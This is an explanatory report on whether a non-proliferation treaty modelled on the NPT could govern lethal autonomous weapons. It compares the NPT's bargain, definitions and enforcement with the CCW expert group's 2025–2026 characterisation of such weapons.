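# Could non-proliferation treaties be applied to autonomous weapons and other automated military technology?

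## Autonomous weapons and non-proliferation treaties: the basics

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without a human carrying out those steps. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. A non-proliferation treaty is an agreement to stop a weapon from spreading to states or groups that do not have it. The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they have mostly considered other kinds of treaty.

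As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Government experts are due to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states have put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The dispute is over whether these rules are enough.

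### Remote-controlled, automated and autonomous

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person in another location picks the target and fires. The MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that Britain's Royal Air Force flew over Afghanistan with bombs and Hellfire missiles, is a standard example. Such drones may have an autopilot and navigate for themselves, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in an early question-and-answer sheet that they still need human operators to select the targets and to activate, direct and fire the weapons.

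An automated weapon gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. An anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes under the pressure of anyone's foot, long after the soldier who buried it has left. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points to a distinction in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The treaty prohibits mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not command-detonated mines, which a soldier watches over and sets off by remote control. The law treats the two differently because a person decides when a command-detonated mine explodes and against whom.

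An autonomous weapon, in the everyday sense, searches an area after launch, compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and attacks when the two match. Israel's Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars, works this way. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles while it looks for a target. The crew sends it towards an area, and when its sensor detects a radar's emissions, it dives on the source. The crew decides to attack radars in that area but does not choose the specific radar or the moment of attack.

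A weapon's type is not always enough to classify it. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, notes that either a person on the ground or onboard sensors may locate the target for a loitering munition. Two drones of the same shape could therefore belong in different categories.

The distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons is not sharp. A Harpy follows a rule, as a mine does, though a more elaborate one. Artificial intelligence doesn't separate the two categories either, since UNODA explains that a weapon can get its autonomy from a pre-defined sequence of actions or from AI tools that derive behaviour from data. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not distinguish between them. It counts as autonomous any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them in response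 to sensor readings and a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. This definition covers mines, though they are unsophisticated, as well as the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship and the active protection systems that do the same for armoured vehicles. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words.

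This partly explains why well-informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. The ICRC says they are already used in armed conflict. *Frequently asked questions*, by the treaty campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, mentions no verified use so far of systems that choose a target by sensor and settle the time and place of attack without human approval, only of "precursor systems". The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), also a campaigning document, says they do exist and names manufacturers in the United States, China, Turkey, Israel and Russia, but concedes that independently verified accounts of their use are limited. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people are thinking of mines and ship guns or of a drone hunting people through a town. States have no agreed definition either, which becomes a serious problem once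 a treaty has to specify what it controls.

Older autonomous weapons operate under tight limits. The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use them against incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually in places where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in position, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused led to treaties specifically on mines. The ICRC is worried about the trend toward using AI for targeting, deploying swarms, and loosening limits on where and against what militaries may use autonomous weapons.

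### Sentry guns, guidance modules and targeting software

"Other automated military technology" covers equipment that comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon and sometimes meets it. This report returns to three examples.

A sentry gun is a gun on a fixed mount with sensors that watch a border or perimeter. UNODA describes sentry systems that can detect and engage targets autonomously and also issue warnings. A sentry gun is an autonomous weapon if it fires by itself, but a remote-controlled gun if it only raises an alarm and a guard has to fire it.

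A drone guidance module is a small computer and camera that steers a drone onto its target over the last stretch of flight. Usually the pilot marks a vehicle on a screen and the module keeps the drone on course, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because "locking on" to a target that a human has already chosen is not selecting one. A module that searches for anything resembling a tank and then attacks it would count. The Future of Life Institute cites a July 2024 *New York Times* report that cheap, widely available components had let Ukrainian start-ups quickly develop drones that track and attack targets autonomously.

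Targeting software sifts surveillance data and proposes targets to a human officer, but does not fire weapons itself. The Israeli military has used one such program, Habsora, in Gaza. The ICRC classes these programs as "decision support systems" and treats them separately from autonomous weapons. The distinction is legally sound because a person still orders the strike, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave out some of the most heavily used military AI.

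### Three kinds of treaty

A non-proliferation treaty limits who may have a weapon. A ban forbids the weapon to every state that joins. A treaty that regulates use lets states keep the weapon but restricts when, where and how they may use it.

Bans are the most sweeping of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions all prohibit development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use, and Human Rights Watch stresses that these prohibitions apply in peacetime as much as in war. Because a ban normally covers transfer, it also helps prevent the weapon from spreading, but unlike a non-proliferation treaty, it allows nobody to keep the weapon.

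The same weapon can come under more than one kind of treaty. States first restricted the use of anti-personnel mines, and many later agreed to a full ban after finding that the restrictions had not prevented the harm. A non-proliferation treaty has covered nuclear weapons since 1970. The more recent Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The kind of treaty a weapon comes under therefore depends at least as much on what states are willing to give up as on the weapon itself.

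The NPT is the model for limiting who has a weapon. It opened for signature in 1968, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. In total, 191 states have joined, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and more countries have ratified it than any other arms limitation or disarmament agreement. Parties can withdraw, and in mid-November 2026 members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to do so, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported.

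States have held most of their discussions about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980. Its purpose, as given in its full title, is to set "prohibitions or restrictions on the use" of weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework to which parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. New rules need the consent of all 128 parties, as Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) notes, so any one party can block them. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) drafts the text on autonomous weapons. Critics object to the convention's limited reach as well as its voting rule. The Future of Life Institute counted 66 UN member states outside it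 in 2024, and argued that, because it focuses on the law of war, it largely fails to address the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

### What the current proposals would do

Nearly all the prominent proposals on autonomous weapons would ban some and regulate the use of the rest, which campaigners call the "two-tier approach". The ICRC's version would ban weapons whose behaviour the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the duration, scale and area of an operation, and use where civilians are present. It would also require human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

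Human Rights Watch derives its proposed prohibitions from a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It would ban systems that always operate without such control, and those that select people using data such as weight, heat or sound. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal in October 2023, when he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged governments to conclude a treaty of "clear prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Governments will not meet that deadline.

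Each of these plans would apply the same prohibitions to every state that signs, rather than dividing the world into states that may keep autonomous weapons and states that may not. Governments that resist a treaty also focus on how armies should behave and hardly question who may own the weapons. Jurist reports that at the November 2026 conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology.

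Applying a non-proliferation treaty would therefore be a different step, and there is a real case for considering it. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* reports that a wide range of state and non-state actors have armed drones, some of which are commercial models with explosives attached. The Future of Life Institute fears that low production costs will attract armed groups to autonomous weapons in particular. The ICRC also acknowledges "specific proliferation risks", though its paper does not cover them. Keeping autonomous weapons away from groups that have no intention of obeying rules on conduct might do more than the rules themselves.

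A non-proliferation treaty for autonomous weapons would be difficult to write because it would have to specify which states may have them. For nuclear weapons, the criterion was whether a state had exploded one before a set date, and only five had. No comparable event shows when a state has acquired an autonomous weapon. By the Future of Life Institute's count, companies in at least five countries already make them, and if mines and ship guns qualify, many armed forces have had them for decades.

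### The working parts of a non-proliferation treaty

Asking whether "the NPT" could apply to autonomous weapons is too coarse a question, because some of its machinery might transfer and some might not. The treaty text, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduces, runs to only eleven articles. For the purpose of comparison it breaks down into five parts:

1. The bargain is what states receive in exchange for giving up the weapon.
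2. The defined item is the thing under control, which in the NPT means nuclear explosive devices and also the "source or special fissionable material", chiefly uranium and plutonium, from which states could make them.
3. Supply controls bind the sellers: no party may export that material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under international inspection.
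4. Verification is the checking, which for the NPT falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, are there to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.
5. Enforcement is what happens to a state that cheats or walks out, and here the NPT's own text provides little beyond a duty to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice of withdrawal, with reasons.

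These parts depend on one another. Inspectors can count only the items that the treaty defines, and exporters have to be able to recognise a restricted item before they can withhold it. A government that gains nothing from the bargain has little reason to let inspectors in.

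## The bargain: what states get for giving up a weapon

Four of the NPT's eleven articles set out the bargain. Under Article I, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help or encourage any other state to acquire them. Under Article II, every other party promises not to accept, make or otherwise acquire these weapons, and not to seek help in making them. The reward is in Article IV, which confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing countries. Under Article VI, each party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

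Some of these promises are much firmer than others. A non-nuclear-weapon state breaks Article II the day it builds a bomb. It is harder to show that a nuclear-weapon state has broken Article VI, because the article requires negotiations but sets no deadline for a result. The treaty text that UNODA reproduces also favours the five nuclear-weapon states in other ways. Only non-nuclear-weapon states have to accept inspections, and any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block an amendment.

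### Why Washington and Moscow drafted it together

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva in August 1967, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Each expected to be safer if fewer governments could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, and the United States had by then dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles. The first joint drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Non-aligned states pressed for a disarmament obligation in the body of the treaty, which became Article VI.

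The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier and failed attempt at control, would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one by Boudreaux and colleagues that compares the plan with the NPT. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. So there were two bargains, an understanding between the superpowers and, built on it, the exchange they offered the rest of the world in Articles IV and VI.

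States that felt threatened needed protection as well as reactors and a promise of disarmament. Several of the countries best able to build a bomb in the 1960s, including West Germany, Italy and Japan, had defence treaties with the United States and could expect its nuclear weapons to deter an attack on them. Washington read Article I as allowing this protection. It could not give allies nuclear weapons or control over them, but it could keep its own weapons on their soil in American custody. The guarantee still matters. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams, 2024) quotes a 2023 NATO communiqué that calls the alliance's strategic nuclear forces, particularly the American ones, the "supreme guarantee" of its members' security.

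States without a nuclear-armed ally got much less. In June 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that they would seek immediate UN Security Council action if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons, though each of the three could veto that action.

### How far nuclear weapons spread

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that almost every state without the bomb joined and did not develop one afterwards.

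A few states gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. Others, such as Sweden, ended their weapons programs before they had a bomb.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. But forecasts are a weak baseline for judging the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he gave his figures, and nobody knows whether so many countries would have acquired nuclear weapons without the treaty.

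The treaty's effect is also hard to measure because states chose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb lost little by signing, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built one. The members' record would therefore look good even if the treaty had no effect. Members also faced other pressures to give up weapons. When the United States learned of a secret South Korean weapons programme in the 1970s, it put heavy pressure on Seoul, which depended on American troops for its defence. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and abandoned the programme in the years that followed, a result that a sceptic would credit to the alliance rather than the treaty.

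Defenders of the treaty can reply that pressure works better with a rule behind it. The United States could ask South Korea to accept what most of the world had already accepted. Membership also gave each country some assurance about its neighbours, who had made the same promise and let in the same inspectors. The treaty probably made a real difference, but mostly in combination with alliances and great-power pressure, and nobody can say how many bombs it prevented. A treaty on autonomous weapons that copied its text but lacked that support would probably achieve less.

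### The fairness complaint and the 2026 conference

The most persistent objection to the NPT is that it permanently divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. India has refused to join partly for this reason. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons make a similar complaint. Williams quotes Beatrice Fihn, a former director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, condemning a system that gives "a handful of nations a monopoly" on the weapons while everyone else bears the consequences.

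The defence of this inequality is that five states already had the bomb in 1968, and that a world with five nuclear powers was safer than one with 25, even for countries that had none. But the non-nuclear states accepted the arrangement on the understanding that the five would work towards disarmament, and they have grown impatient. In 2000 and 2010 the parties agreed on lists of practical steps, including irreversible reductions in arsenals, but Williams reports that they now disagree about whether those commitments are binding. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

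The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had gone through four versions of the text (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*). According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

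Observers disagree about how serious the treaty's problems are. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 it was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London think tank BASIC, instead finds a structural strain, in which governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, though each was originally meant to depend on the others.

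The 2026 draft supports BASIC's view. The news agency IPS (2026) reported that the final version weakened much of the language on nuclear states' obligations, and the Arms Control Association found no specific or time-bound disarmament commitments in it. Even a deal on Iran would have left the main complaint unanswered. The dispute over fairness also predates the present crises. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, notes that the fourth review conference, in 1990, ended without a declaration because of disputes over disarmament, a test ban and the lack of "negative security assurances", meaning promises by nuclear states not to use the bomb against countries without one.

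The treaty remains in force, and its members still generally support it. But CIRGOM notes in a policy brief from Laval University that some non-nuclear states are now discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons or host another country's. Anyone proposing a similar bargain for autonomous weapons would be asking governments to sign it while this one is under strain.

### Who could keep autonomous weapons?

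The NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to build a weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also use a past date, but the resulting list would be strange. If it recognised only the five countries where the Future of Life Institute names manufacturers, it would put Turkey in the privileged group and leave out Britain, France, India and Ukraine. None of those four seems likely to agree.

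The drafters could lengthen the list until it included every serious military power. The treaty would then bind only the states least able to build the weapons, which would make it less useful and more insulting. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

Article I would also require the holders to give up more than it did in 1968. None of the five nuclear powers sold bombs abroad, so they lost no sales by promising not to transfer them. Turkish and Israeli companies export armed drones and loitering munitions, and their governments would have to give up some of those sales and the influence that comes with them.

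The NPT also could not have existed without an understanding between the great powers. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the United States and China lead in AI. A new treaty would therefore need both. Boudreaux and colleagues think an agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint. Williams adds that governments tend to resist limits on a new technology until they understand its military uses. The nuclear powers had a strong reason to keep other states from getting the bomb, since a single new nuclear state could destroy their cities. The United States and China have less reason to keep a country from acquiring a few hundred autonomous drones, which would be only a nuisance to them and which they might want to sell.

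It might be easier to draw the line between governments and armed groups. Every state could keep autonomous weapons, and all would promise not to let militias, insurgents or criminal gangs have them. This would avoid having to decide which states are recognised holders, and it fits an interest that the great powers share, but it would not limit the spread of the weapons from one army to another. Another possibility is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", one of the proposals in Hatz's review. It would accept a limited spread of advanced AI, set rules on how states use it and share the benefits. Holders would then have duties from the start, and the treaty would look less like permission for a few states to have what others cannot.

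### What would states get for abstaining?

Nuclear energy was a good thing to offer in 1968 because many governments wanted it, few could develop it alone, and a small number of countries had the reactors and fuel. No small group of countries controls civilian AI and drones, which anyone can buy, so a treaty can't offer governments access to them as a reward. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as a technology with countless uses outside the military. McNamara expects much of AI to be relatively easy to copy or adapt once someone has paid for the initial development.

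The most advanced computer chips are the main exception, because only a few companies can make them. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, also included in Hatz's review, relies on this limited supply. Participating states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit other states' access to essential inputs. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

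This bargain is an awkward fit for autonomous weapons. Under the NPT, a state that refused the deal could lose access to some of the material and equipment it needed for a bomb. But a state that lost access to data-centre chips could still build autonomous drones, because a drone guidance module runs on a small, cheap computer. Access to the chips would therefore be only a reward for abstaining. That might be enough for a government that cares about its AI industry and has no enemy on its border.

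Rewards can also lose their value. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear states the benefits of "peaceful nuclear explosions" at the lowest possible price. Engineers once hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours, but no country ever took up the offer. AI is changing much faster than nuclear engineering did, so a benefit that looks generous when states sign a treaty could be worthless within a few years.

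Protection would be the hardest thing to supply. Nuclear guarantees suited the problem because an ally could promise to retaliate for a rare and catastrophic attack, and could do so from the other side of the world. Autonomous weapons are useful in ordinary fighting. *Human Rights in Conflict Situation*, a master's thesis (Torogul kyzy, 2025), lists advantages that earlier researchers identified: one person can do work that used to need a team, forces can cover a larger area, and soldiers can stay out of the most dangerous operations. A state that gave up these advantages would be weaker every day of a war, and a promise of retaliation would not compensate for that.

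An ally could fill the gap by sending its own troops or autonomous weapons. The United States already keeps nuclear weapons in Europe under American control, and a treaty with the same wording as Articles I and II of the NPT would allow a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. But the deployment would have to be large and permanent, and few countries have an ally willing to provide one. Ukraine shows what can happen to countries without such an ally. In 1994, Britain, Russia and the United States pledged to respect its borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine now relies heavily on drones to defend itself, and its government would be less willing than almost any other to give them up in exchange for an assurance.

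Abstaining states would presumably also want an equivalent of Article VI. After more than fifty years of waiting for nuclear disarmament, they would have good reason to demand a deadline for the holders to give up their weapons. If the holders agreed, the treaty would in effect become a ban with a transition period.

### What the nuclear case can teach

Those difficulties concern the bargain, but the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks at what else kept nuclear weapons in check. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he argues that the nuclear experience offers three lessons despite the key differences between nuclear weapons and military AI.

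One lesson is that institutions can turn restraint into a norm, which can slow a weapon's spread or even reverse it. McNamara points to the NPT, which helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and suggests that a global framework could do the same for dangerous uses of AI. Another is that "epistemic communities", networks of experts whom governments trust on a technical subject, can contribute to arms control. Maas finds that such groups, when organised, can be effective in prompting it. McNamara agrees that they matter but cautions that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes did.

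Maas also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system combine in a way that its designers did not foresee. He concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. Most current proposals on autonomous weapons rely on some form of human control, but a supervisor with an off switch can do little if the failure is over before anyone notices it.

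The three lessons could apply to a ban or to rules on use as well as to a non-proliferation treaty, because none of them depends on finding a benefit to offer in place of nuclear energy or on deciding which states to recognise as holders of the weapons.

Critics think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading, and Hatz collects their reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Governments also disagree about the danger, and no event like Hiroshima has created shared alarm about AI. McNamara reports that some experts think the analogy distracts from the new rules that AI needs.

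Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the critics are wrong to judge the analogy only as a template. Nuclear history also gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They can learn from finding that a nuclear policy doesn't work for AI, too. This is a fair defence of studying the NPT, although it concedes most of the critics' case against copying it.

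The critics' case is strongest against a treaty on AI as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a ban on all military uses of AI likely infeasible but think agreement is possible in specific cases. Autonomous weapons are a much narrower category than AI, and a finished weapon such as the Harpy has no civilian use. The objection is stronger against a treaty that covers a weapon's parts, because farmers also buy drones with cameras and software that recognises objects.

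## Defining what would be controlled

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but it does not define a nuclear weapon, relying instead on a common understanding of the term. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments signed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, shows that a definition was possible. It describes a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to use in war.

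The omission has caused little trouble, mainly because the controls apply to a material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both hard to make. The IAEA's statute lists them by isotope, so inspectors can measure what a sample is and how much of it there is, whatever its owner intends. The treaty also bans all "nuclear explosive devices" for non-nuclear states, so a member could not evade the ban by claiming that its bomb was for a peaceful use such as digging canals.

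Article II forbids "manufacture" but doesn't define where it starts, which leaves grey areas. William Foster, who had led the American delegation, told senators in 1968 that building a prototype would count, as would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Paper designs and computer models are harder to classify, though a government that has them still can't build a bomb without nuclear material.

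Autonomous weapons have no equivalent of plutonium. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Killer Robots* (Douglas, 2023) points out that they are, strictly speaking, systems for controlling weapons. When an army automates the job of a soldier with a rifle, the rifle stays the same and a computer program does the aiming and shooting. Engineers can add that function to a drone, a ship or a gun on a fence, and can usually switch it off.

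### Technology, the human role and function

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research sorted the definitions that states and organisations had proposed into three approaches, which Douglas summarises.

Arms control treaties typically use technology-centred definitions, which list technical features, such as range and payload, that an official can check. For autonomous weapons, a drafter might write "any munition with a camera and target-recognition software". That would cover most AI-guided drones, but it would miss the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, and wrongly include drones whose software only helps a pilot keep a chosen target in view. A longer list would soon be out of date. Douglas quotes the objection that autonomy is "a characteristic, not a thing in and of itself", since one object may have autonomous, automatic and human-operated modes. Douglas concludes that a technical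 definition would be too convoluted to work.

A human-centred definition is based on what the person no longer does. This is usually described in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. Douglas finds this the most intuitive approach, and it is close to what most people object to. But a weapon's exterior doesn't show how its crew will use it. The loop is also a poor measure of how much thought goes into an attack. An operator who has four seconds to approve each strike is formally in the loop, but may do little more than press a key.

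A function-centred definition is based on the tasks a machine performs, whatever technology it uses. The ICRC's definition is of this type. It still works well when technology changes, but it includes mines and ship guns and excludes targeting software.

Many definitions mix these approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, describes systems that independently identify a target using sensors and algorithms, then destroy it with an "onboard weapon system" without manual human control. By that description, autonomous weapons are "not yet in widespread development". The word "onboard" could exclude a pair of drones in which one finds the target and the other attacks it.

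Even the functions are hard to separate. Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper on target selection, explains that armed forces narrow down possible targets in stages, by applying operational and legal criteria. Someone decides that enemy tanks in a certain valley are targets before a drone picks one, so no machine does all the identifying or selecting. Sari would therefore focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

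Whether the operator or the system selects the target matters in law, because an attacker has a duty to verify the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that an operator who preselects a target can finish the checks before launching the weapon. If the system selects the target, the operator cannot finish them before launch, because nobody yet knows which object the system will attack.

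### The expert group's wording

In October, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed the definition among the expert group's key disagreements. By December, the group had provisional wording, which it called a "characterisation". This wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the weapons mostly by their functions and ends with a condition about the human role.

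The definition begins with "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", so the system does not have to be a single object. A sensor tower and a gun that fires on its signal would count as one system.

The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", so a weapon that performs only two of these tasks falls outside the definition. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had just put "identify" back into the text, and that some participants worried this would narrow it. If a commander loads the description of a type of tank, and a drone then finds and attacks matching vehicles, the commander's government could argue that a human did the identifying. To prevent this, the chair added a sub-paragraph stating that a system still counts if a person sets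 the parameters of its targets. A few participants thought the addition inadequate.

Finally, the system must do all this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Confirming each target counts as intervention, but only launching the weapon does not, since the launch comes before the tasks. A supervisor with an abort button is harder to classify, but presumably does not intervene until they press it.

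Under one of two further sub-paragraphs, a government cannot exempt a weapon because it only injures people or destroys objects, even though the name includes the word "lethal". The other lets states change the wording later or exclude certain types of system.

In its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group returned to the passage, which was by then paragraph 25 of its draft report. Much of the argument was about individual words. Israel wanted the text to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, while Britain, Norway, Canada and others wanted "can" instead of "to". With "to", a government could claim that it had assembled the components for some other purpose. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Ireland opposed any reference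 to what a system is designed to do, which it considered a loophole.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding on 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he explains that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation. A system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals to include them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly covers nuclear explosives regardless of their purpose. Unlike a nuclear capability, however, an autonomous capability can be given to a country by sending it a file.

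Paragraph 25 also excludes a system from the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". This exempts a fire-and-forget missile launched at a particular aircraft that the pilot has picked out, and a drone guidance module that locks on to a vehicle the drone's pilot has marked.

States disagreed about how large a group could be. In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Norway gave two examples of what it thought the exclusion covered: an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. "Enemy vehicles" in general would not qualify. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member. In den Bosch kept the other word order but explained it fairly strictly, saying that the group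 has to be something like a particular formation that the personnel have identified. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, he explained, the exclusion does not apply.

Another difficulty was the time between the operator's choice of target and the attack. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. A convoy that was purely military at noon may have ambulances in it by evening. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also set the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that what matters is who chooses the target. China objected that users of passively triggered weapons, which date back to the First World War, can never know the exact moment of attack, so Brazil's condition would make the definition cover many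 weapons that are not autonomous. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, only anticipate them. On 4 September, In den Bosch explained what counts as a group, but not how long an operator's choice stays valid.

Several governments, including Israel, Greece and South Korea, also wanted to include the words "with lethal force". Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons. The chair's solution was to read the opening words and the sub-paragraph on effects as one package.

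The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. Turkey had already stated on record that it considers paragraph 25 merely descriptive and open to change. Even so, after more than a decade of talks, governments with positions as different as those of Russia, Israel and Ireland had accepted the same description of an autonomous weapon.

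### The same munition before and after an update

A loitering munition might search for tanks, send an operator a picture when its software finds one, and attack only if the operator presses a key. The manufacturer could later send out an update that removes the need for the operator's approval, without changing the airframe, camera, warhead or recognition software.

The table shows whether each definition would cover the two versions, and a ship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode.

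| Definition | Munition that asks for confirmation | Munition after the update | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: has a camera, recognition software and a warhead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human role: nobody approves each attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Function: selects and attacks targets itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert group, December 2025 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
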